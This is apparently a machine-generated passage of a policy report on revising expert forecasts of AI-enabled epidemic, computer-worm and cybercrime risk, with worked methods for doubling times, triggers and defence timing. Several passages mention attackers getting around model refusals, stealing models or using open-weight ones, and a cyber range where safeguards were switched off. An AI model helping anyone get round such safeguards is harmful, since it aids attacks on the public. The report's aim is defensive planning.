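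The two groups may still have been made up of different kinds of people. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that the researchers invited about 1,500 experts to the July 2025 study and only 46 finished it. The invitation warned that it would take 5 to 15 hours. People who already worry about engineered viruses are probably more willing to give up that much time, so the experts' estimates may have been higher than their profession's. This is a good reason to doubt that the first 0.3% represents the profession's view. It explains the second 0.3% only if the later group had started much lower, at perhaps 0.06%, and had already raised its estimate fivefold. The institute could settle this by asking the original 46 the question again.

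Medians from different questions may also be inconsistent with one another, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that a group's average revision can differ greatly from its members' revisions. This makes the 0.17% figure less reliable, because it combines answers that may come from different people. The 1.5% figure is unaffected, because it would have been the exact new median if every expert had adopted their own conditional estimate when AI reached the milestone.

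A more promising explanation is that respondents treated the milestone as a sign of fast progress, not as a direct cause of epidemics. People asked to suppose that AI will match virologists years earlier than expected may assume that AI is advancing very quickly in general, and so expect 2028 to be more dangerous. Forecasters do associate faster progress with greater danger. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

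By itself, this doesn't justify leaving the estimate at 0.3%, because a sign of danger should raise an estimate as much as a cause would. A falling barometer should make people expect rain even though it doesn't cause it. But a sign is weaker evidence if it has another explanation. AI matched the virologists partly because their scores were much lower than the test's makers had expected, and low human scores aren't evidence that AI is advancing quickly. A respondent who had imagined a team scoring 80% was estimating the risk from a system far more capable than o3.

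### What the trial changed

The second group gave its first estimate before learning the results of Active Site's trial, so those results can explain only the later fall. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The 15 who had predicted the trial best started lower, at 0.18%, and moved to 0.10%.

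The institute also asked respondents to estimate the risk in 2028 if a repeat of the trial with newer models found higher success rates. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Before learning the trial's results, the median respondent had expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed, which would have been more consistent with a risk estimate of about 0.7% than 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the conditional estimates concern later models, but it suggests that many people gave an overall figure without working through what they believed about AI.

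The July 2025 study had reported the 0.3% figure by then, and some respondents may have anchored on it. Most likely, many people never revised their estimates as the earlier answers implied they should, while others had reasonable grounds to think that a high score on a written test was less alarming than it had once sounded.

### A condition closer to the harm

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only attacks by one person or a very small group, and ties the risk to a trial instead of a test score. The trial must find that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus. AI must also help such people write attack plans that a panel of security specialists judges satisfactory. If both happen and nobody adds safeguards, Righetti estimates that the yearly risk of an epidemic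 from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the two estimates, and their medians were 0.1% and 0.6%.

Righetti's calculation multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. AI raises the number of capable people about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are graduates without laboratory doctorates, who Righetti assumes are much less likely than specialists to attempt an attack. He also assumes that better odds of success would make these graduates twice as likely to try, an adjustment that several reviewers found too speculative to include. The uncertainty is very large with or without this assumption, and the 90% range for the higher estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%.

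The trial's definition also excludes models that show extreme gains in improving themselves, such as the ability to replace a top machine-learning engineer. This stops respondents from raising their estimates merely because they imagine AI advancing rapidly in every area. Respondents to the July 2025 survey gave broadly similar answers to the most comparable question, with estimates rising from about 0.3% to 2%. Righetti suggests that his own starting figure is lower because it excludes laboratory accidents.

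No published trial has met this condition. The tasks in Active Site's trial were easier than making influenza, and participants with AI did no better overall than those without it. Someone who relies on Righetti's estimates should therefore keep their own estimate near 0.15% for now, even though AI has far surpassed virologists on the VCT.

### What safeguards would be worth

Experts in the July 2025 study thought safeguards could remove most of the risk added by AI. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if two kinds of protection were also in place. First, developers would have to keep the most capable models' weights private and stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous answers. Second, the major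 economies would have to make DNA-order screening compulsory. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

If the second group assumed that such protections would be in place by 2028, an estimate of 0.3% or 0.4% would make sense even if AI far outperformed the virologists. Several developers have put biological safeguards on their own models, but a planner who uses the 0.4% figure is also relying on mandatory screening of DNA orders, which the major economies do not appear to have adopted. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends that the US require screening of all orders longer than 50 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, including those from private companies.

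This estimate is also a conditional forecast, and it has the same weaknesses as the others. Nobody has tested whether screening and model safeguards would cut the risk by two-thirds, and the same experts misjudged when AI would match the virologists. Their answer is evidence that specialists consider these measures worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining risk would be 0.4%.

### Computer worms

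Halstead and Righetti asked how reaching the Elite Exploit Uplift milestone would change the damage from computer worms in 2026. AI reaches this milestone when it lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write exceptionally powerful attack code. The baseline probabilities below are the reported estimates divided by the reported increases.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion of damage, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
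| The same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The two groups agree fairly well that the milestone would multiply the risk by three to five. They agree much less on the level of risk, and the authors find the baseline damage figures implausible. Only two worms since 2009 have caused at least $1 billion in damage, which suggests an average of around $1 billion a year. Applying the multiplier to that historical figure would be safer, and gives $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The authors' own model, which combines attackers' skill and willingness with the damage per attack, gives $1 billion to $10 billion a year in added damage from the first major worm.

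Nobody knows whether AI has reached this milestone, so a planner has to weight the two estimates. Someone who trusts the experts and thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has reached it would put the risk of a $10 billion worm at 0.3 × 41% + 0.7 × 12%, or about 21%. That is probably a little low, because the 12% baseline assumes no improvement in AI after the survey. Mythos has made that assumption false, whether or not it meets the milestone's definition. The estimates also cover only 2026, so using them for 2027 assumes that software will be about as vulnerable as before.

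The higher estimates are for an open-weight model without safeguards, but the survey also asked about two alternatives. In one, the developer keeps the model private and trains it to refuse to write exploits. In the other, four large software companies and three organisations that pay people to report flaws get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else. The median respondent in each group expected both policies to reduce the risk, but individuals disagreed widely about how much.

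Respondents thought that refusals would mostly stop less skilled attackers, since more capable ones could find ways around them, or steal the model and sell exploits to others. They also expected refusals to hinder honest security researchers, whose requests look much like an attacker's. Several doubted that a four-month head start was long enough to find and fix the most important flaws, and some argued that releasing the model afterwards would undo most of the benefit.

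Halstead and Righetti's evidence on patching suggests that four months would help with some flaws but not others. They think it plausible that users of popular software install 90% of fixes within two weeks to three months of release. If defenders found a flaw in the first few weeks, they could therefore get a fix onto most machines before attackers got the model, but a flaw found in the third month might still be open on many machines by then. Halstead and Righetti expect the larger benefit to come after 6 to 12 months, as new software that AI has checked before release replaces the old.

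Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to about 150 vetted organisations resembled the head start, but it involved many more defenders and no plan to let everyone download the model later. If the organisations published how many flaws they fixed before attackers had comparable models, and how quickly they fixed them, this could provide better evidence than the survey.

### Cybercrime losses

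In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The last row of the table extrapolates from the growth between 2022 and 2025, when reported losses rose from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion.

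| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Past growth continued | $26 billion | $42 billion | $86 billion |

Experts expect losses in 2031 to be about 50% higher if AI progress is rapid. But even their forecast for rapid progress is lower than losses would be if the current trend continued. They may have good reasons, since growth of 27% a year is hard to sustain, but forecasters have often wrongly expected AI trends to slow down. A company that budgets for $46 billion because it expects slow AI progress is also assuming that the growth rate of fraud will fall by about half.

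The two forecasts in the 2026 column are $6 billion apart, even though the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and more than a third of 2026 had passed when the survey opened. AI's abilities in 2030 cannot cause fraud in 2026, so respondents must have treated rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI would already be more capable in 2026. The gap is still surprisingly wide. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that people who complained to the FBI in 2025 linked only $893 million of their losses to AI, about 4% of the total. Victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI, so the real figure is probably higher.

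### Deciding whether to change an estimate

A planner who learns that AI has reached a milestone can work through the following steps.

1. **Check the condition word for word**, including any assumptions about dates, safeguards and who can use the model. If it is unclear whether the condition holds, weight the estimates with and without it, as in the worm example.
2. **Start from the conditional estimate.** For the virology milestone this means starting at 1.5% and looking for reasons to go lower, instead of starting at 0.3% and looking for reasons to go higher. The order matters because of anchoring.
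3. **List what the respondents did not know**, and write down how far each item moves the estimate. The virologists' low scores, the trial's results and the safeguards that developers have added all argue for less than 1.5%. The large improvement in models since o3 argues for more. A planner might reasonably settle between 0.4% and 1%, but other people could weigh the same evidence differently.
4. **Ask the original respondents again**, and show them their earlier answers. Anyone who doesn't move to their own conditional estimate should explain why. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a check of this kind for their own questions, the first of which resolve in 2030. The virology survey could provide one now.
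5. **If the estimate ends up where it began, say which earlier answer was wrong.** An expert who said 1.5% and now says 0.3%, with no new evidence to point to, is withdrawing the first answer. That expert's other conditional estimates, including those for safeguards, then deserve less trust too.
6. **Work out whether the decision depends on the answer.** For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, a yearly risk of 0.2% means 200 expected deaths a year and a risk of 1.5% means 1,500. If mandatory DNA screening is worth its cost at 200, a government can begin without settling which estimate is right.

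## Projecting attackers' capability forward

Forecasters underestimated models' test scores but overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory, so planners cannot fix the next survey by applying a standard correction to its median. They can do better by measuring what models do now, projecting test scores, help to novices and actual harm separately, and working out in advance when each defence has to start.

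### Starting from what models do now

Some of the best current evidence on hacking comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that testers ask a model to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a range with stronger security than an earlier one and no planted weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in all 11 completed runs, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

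AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not do this today. An attacker would have to get around the safeguards, steal the model or wait for an open-weight model that is as good. In 2025, AISI put the gap between the best proprietary and open models at four to eight months. If that gap still holds and applies to hacking, attackers could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and July 2027. This estimate is rough, but it is better than assuming that attackers already have the best model or will never get it.

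### Separate projections for tests, help and harm

Test scores are the easiest of these to project, because researchers measure them often and they have risen fairly steadily.

A projection of how much AI helps real people needs its own starting point, preferably a trial. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of people could write one with the internet alone, about 34% could with AI. But novices in Active Site's study did no better with AI on the three core laboratory tasks, so a planner should project help with written plans separately from help with laboratory work.

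Harm has grown much more slowly than capability. In early 2023, models in AISI's tests could complete cyber tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could complete tasks that take an expert over an hour, at least a sixfold increase. Losses reported to the FBI only doubled between 2022 and 2025, to nearly $21 billion. A forecast that assumed losses would grow as fast as task length would have predicted more than $60 billion for 2025. Harm also depends on how many people attack, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves, so a projection should start from recorded harm and then estimate how much AI would multiply it.

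### Extrapolating from a doubling time

Time horizons make it possible to turn a trend in test results into a date. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length / present length)

Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours, and a planner is worried about tasks that take 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The target is 20 times as long, which is log₂(20), or about 4.3, doublings. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, AI would reach the target in about 16 months.

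Other doubling times lead to very different projections. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average of seven months since 2019 on software and research tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated eight months for hacking. It shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, using models released since late 2024, and does not appear to have published a newer figure.

| Tasks and date of estimate | Doubling time | Time from 8 to 160 hours |
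|---|---|---|
| Largely software, METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 16 months |
| Cyber, AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 20 months |
| Software and research, METR, 2025 | 7 months | 30 months |
| Cyber, AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 35 months |

For hacking, 20 months is a better guess than 35, and may still be too long. AISI had described the eight-month figure as an upper bound, so progress was probably at least that fast. AISI found that the newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. However, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even that trend.

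The projected date also depends on the current time horizon. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder software tasks. From there, AI would need only 2.6 more doublings to reach 160 hours, which would take about nine months at METR's rate. If the measured horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler thought possible, the date would move by a little over four months. Assuming a doubling time of eight months instead of 3.6 would move it more.

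The planner also has to choose a success rate. If the horizon at 80% success is a fifth as long as the horizon at 50%, AI will reach a given task length at 80% about eight months later than at 50%. An attacker who can target thousands of companies may accept a model that usually fails, while one with a single chance at a well-guarded target needs a reliable model. A post for METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures human labour, so a 160-hour horizon does not mean that AI can work unsupervised for 160 hours.

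### What breaks the trend

A trend can speed up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own code, using log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so a year of progress at the old rate now takes about seven weeks. Anyone who had extended the old trend would have been badly wrong within months, though these figures come from one company and don't measure hacking.

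AI may be causing some of the acceleration by doing AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's work on research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

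The recent models behind the 3.6-month doubling time already reflect at least some of the acceleration, so halving that figure would be a mistake. A milder assumption is that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. AI would then go from 8 to 160 hours in about 13 months instead of 16. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, AI would need about 18 months. Growth might slow if companies can no longer increase spending on a new training method as quickly as they did at first.

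The tests can also become too easy to measure the best models. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six every time. A projection to 160 hours is about 13 times as long as the longest task, and nobody knows whether the trend holds that far out. METR had a similar problem in 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range and that their topics were public, so a developer could have trained for them, perhaps without meaning to.

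Progress may also be slower on work that is hard to check automatically. Epoch AI found that progress had clearly accelerated since 2024 in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check answers, but warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

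*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with the length of tasks that models complete in real use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's doubling rate, real work would be about 18 months behind the tests. Naam finds that the gap is growing.

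The lag is probably shorter for hacking than for research, because a model can find out at once whether an exploit works and try again if it fails. Staying hidden for weeks in a network with alert defenders is harder to practise, and AISI says its trend cannot show how well models would do against real, defended systems. A planner could reasonably use the test trend for exploit writing and add a delay of some months for long campaigns.

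### Why biology has no doubling time

Measuring a time horizon requires many tasks of different lengths, where the time a person needs roughly matches how hard the task is for AI. Biology doesn't have such a set of tasks. A specialist answers a virology question in minutes, while growing cells takes days, mostly because cells grow slowly. A language model also can't do laboratory work by itself, so a test would measure the laboratory skill of the person working with it as well as the model's ability.

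AISI instead compares models' scores with its specialists' score of 38%. The best models in 2025 scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. This measure can't keep doubling, because a perfect score would be only 2.6 times the specialists' score. It also can't be converted into a number of novices who could make a virus.

A biology projection therefore needs separate milestones for written troubleshooting, feasible protocols, single laboratory tasks and a complete procedure. The planner can record the latest result for each and ask forecasters about the next one. Models passed the first two milestones long ago. For single laboratory tasks, the best evidence is still Active Site's trial of models from mid-2025, which is now old enough that a planner should allow a wide margin of error.

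### Three ways to correct an expert forecast

Suppose that at the end of 2026 experts give a milestone a 10% chance of being reached by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2031. A planner knows that similar forecasts have been wrong and wants to adjust this one.

Shortening the remaining wait is a more sensible correction than moving every date earlier by the same number of years. Respondents foresaw about half of the progress on Cybench, so a planner might halve the wait, moving the median from 2031 to mid-2029 and the 10% date to the end of 2027. Subtracting five years, roughly the size of the virology error, would move the 2031 median to 2026, but it would also move a median of 2029 to 2024, which can't be right if the milestone still hasn't arrived.

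A few errors are a poor basis for correcting every forecast. Everyone has noticed the capabilities that arrived sooner than forecast, but these are little help in judging forecasts that may yet prove too early. Moving every date earlier would also have made the forecasts about laboratory novices worse. Experts who have read about the misses may have already moved their dates, so a planner who moves them again could be correcting twice.

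Cotra's forecasts of the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 show that a correction can overshoot. In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, Cotra replaced that forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours. Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours in November, which is much closer to the January forecast and well inside its range. The tasks had changed by then, so the comparison is rough.

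Widening the range moves the early and late dates further apart without changing the median. The 10% date might become the end of 2027, and the 90% date might move from 2040 to 2045. This is an honest response to thin evidence, but it doesn't correct a median that is too late. If planners do it for every threat, all of them start to look urgent, and planners can't decide which defence to pay for first. It is also unclear whether forecasters' ranges are too narrow. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 81%, although they covered only five tests.

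The planner can also average the experts' forecast with a trend. Averaging the probabilities is better than averaging the dates. If a trend gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and the experts give 10%, equal weights produce 35%. Averaging a trend date of the end of 2028 with the experts' date of the end of 2031 would give mid-2030 and leave out the 35% chance of arrival by the end of 2028.

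The median participant in the 2022 tournament showed no sign of beating a simple trend formula, which is some evidence for this approach. But trends also miss. In January, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, lower than her own forecast. The larger difficulty is translating a trend in task length into the milestone. Nobody knows what time horizon would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits, and a planner who guesses 40 hours will get a much earlier date than one who guesses 400.

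For test scores, averaging the expert forecast with a trend seems the best of these methods, with at least half the weight on the trend. There is no good trend for help to novices or for harm, so it makes more sense to start from the latest trial or the recorded losses and widen the range. Moving every date earlier is hard to justify unless the same forecasters have repeatedly predicted dates that were too late on the same kind of question.

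### When to start a two-year defence

If the defence takes two years to build, a planner who uses the experts' forecast uncorrected would need to start by the end of 2029 to be ready by the median date, the end of 2031. To be ready in case the capability arrives by the end of 2028, which the forecast gives a one-in-ten chance, the planner would need to start by the end of 2026.

The earlier start provides three more years of protection, from the end of 2028 to the end of 2031. If the chance that attackers have the ability rises evenly from 10% to 50% over that period, it averages 30%, so the later start leaves the country exposed for an expected 0.9 years (3 × 0.3). Avoiding this exposure means running the defence for three extra years, so the earlier start is worth it if a year of exposure would do more than about 3.3 times as much damage as the defence costs to run for a year. For a defence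 that costs £10 million a year to run, the break-even point is about £33 million of preventable damage a year.

This calculation overstates the benefit of starting early because it assumes that a government on the later schedule would not speed up if the ability appeared in 2028, and that a defence designed in 2026 would still work in 2031. A filter built to stop today's attacks may be obsolete before anyone needs it, and the people who build it could have been dealing with present threats. If a government prepares early for ten dangers and only two arrive early, it also spends resources on the other eight sooner than it needs to.

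Splitting the work reduces the cost. If the first of the two years is spent on design, consultation and legislation, and takes a tenth of the budget, the government can do that part immediately. The expensive part will then take only one more year, so the government can wait until the end of 2027 to decide on it without giving up protection against the early case.

### Planning by measured triggers

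A government can also agree to start when a test shows that AI has reached a stated level. This avoids relying on a date, but the trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work. The right level is

trigger length = target length / 2^(time to build / doubling time)

For a target of 160-hour tasks, the triggers are as follows.

| Time to build the defence | Trigger if doubling takes 3.6 months | 4.7 months | 8 months |
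|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50 hours | 66 hours | 95 hours |
| 12 months | 16 hours | 27 hours | 57 hours |
| 24 months | 1.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 20 hours |

The best model measured by January 2026 had a horizon of about five hours. At the two faster rates, that is already past the trigger for a two-year defence, at least for software tasks. Slow defences therefore need a date instead of a trigger, though triggers still suit work that defenders can finish in a few months, such as taking old systems off the internet or hiring more people to install patches.

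The trigger should be lower to allow for testing time too. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December. But designing, building and securing the range had taken five months, long enough for time horizons to grow 2.6-fold at METR's rate.

A pass-or-fail trigger may give no warning. On AISI's range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so a government waiting for the first success would have been alerted only once a model could attack reliably. Counting the steps each model completes, as AISI did on an earlier 32-step range, is better because it shows progress before any model reaches the end.

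Developers' danger ratings are convenient triggers for preparations, but they can come too late. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking when it launched the model in November, and AISI said its results supported that rating. A plan triggered by the first Critical rating would only be starting now, when the model can already break into a hardened network. In biology, a novice trial would be the most convincing trigger, but Active Site's ran in the summer of 2025 and its results did not appear until 2026. Planners could start cheap preparations when a model does well on a written protocol test and wait for the trial result before starting expensive ones, though the written test will sometimes raise a false alarm.

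It is safest to use both methods and begin work on a fixed date or when the trigger is met, whichever comes first. Ministers or managers should approve the money beforehand, because otherwise the test result will only lead to arguments about whether the test was sound.

### How often to ask again

Forecasts of AI ability go out of date quickly. AI had almost reached the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. The survey repeated the institute's question about AI's impact after nine months, during which time horizons grow more than fivefold at METR's current rate. Security agencies now give similar advice. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes their warning that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". After the latest range results, NCSC's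 *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told all organisations that AI progress had changed their risks. The agency considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, a security firm's summary of the advice.

A reasonable schedule is to update test results every three months, slightly less than one doubling time, and to survey experts every six months. More frequent surveys would tire a small panel and cause some members to drop out, so the six-monthly survey should also be short. Figures for harm mostly appear once a year, so the harm projection needs revising only that often unless a major attack occurs. An extra round should start at once if a trigger is met or a model's results fall far from the trend.

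### Nine predictions about a first attack

In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examined how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major terrorist attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, may occur. Planners could add these predictions to their record.

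The predictions describe how an attack would happen if there were one. They give no date, and a year without an attack neither supports nor refutes them. Anyone who wants to score them should decide beforehand how much damage makes an attack "major", how much help from AI makes it "AI-enabled" and who will judge. AI's contribution will be difficult to assess because investigators may never see the attacker's conversations with a model. An attack should probably not count as AI-enabled if the model only answered a few questions the attacker could have looked up.

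The planner should also write down a probability for each prediction before any attack. If each had a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, eight or more of the nine would come true about 7% of the time. But the predictions are unlikely to be independent, because they are all about the same attack. A prediction about the type of model and one about its missing safeguards, for example, would tend to be right or wrong together. A high score would therefore be weaker evidence of skill than the same score on forecasts of nine different events.

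The analysis of mistakes can be useful sooner, because a government can check now whether developers, distributors or its own agencies are making them. It can also compare smaller incidents and foiled plots with the predicted pattern. Those cases wouldn't settle predictions about the first major attack, but if several followed a different route, the government would have good reason to reconsider which defences to build first.
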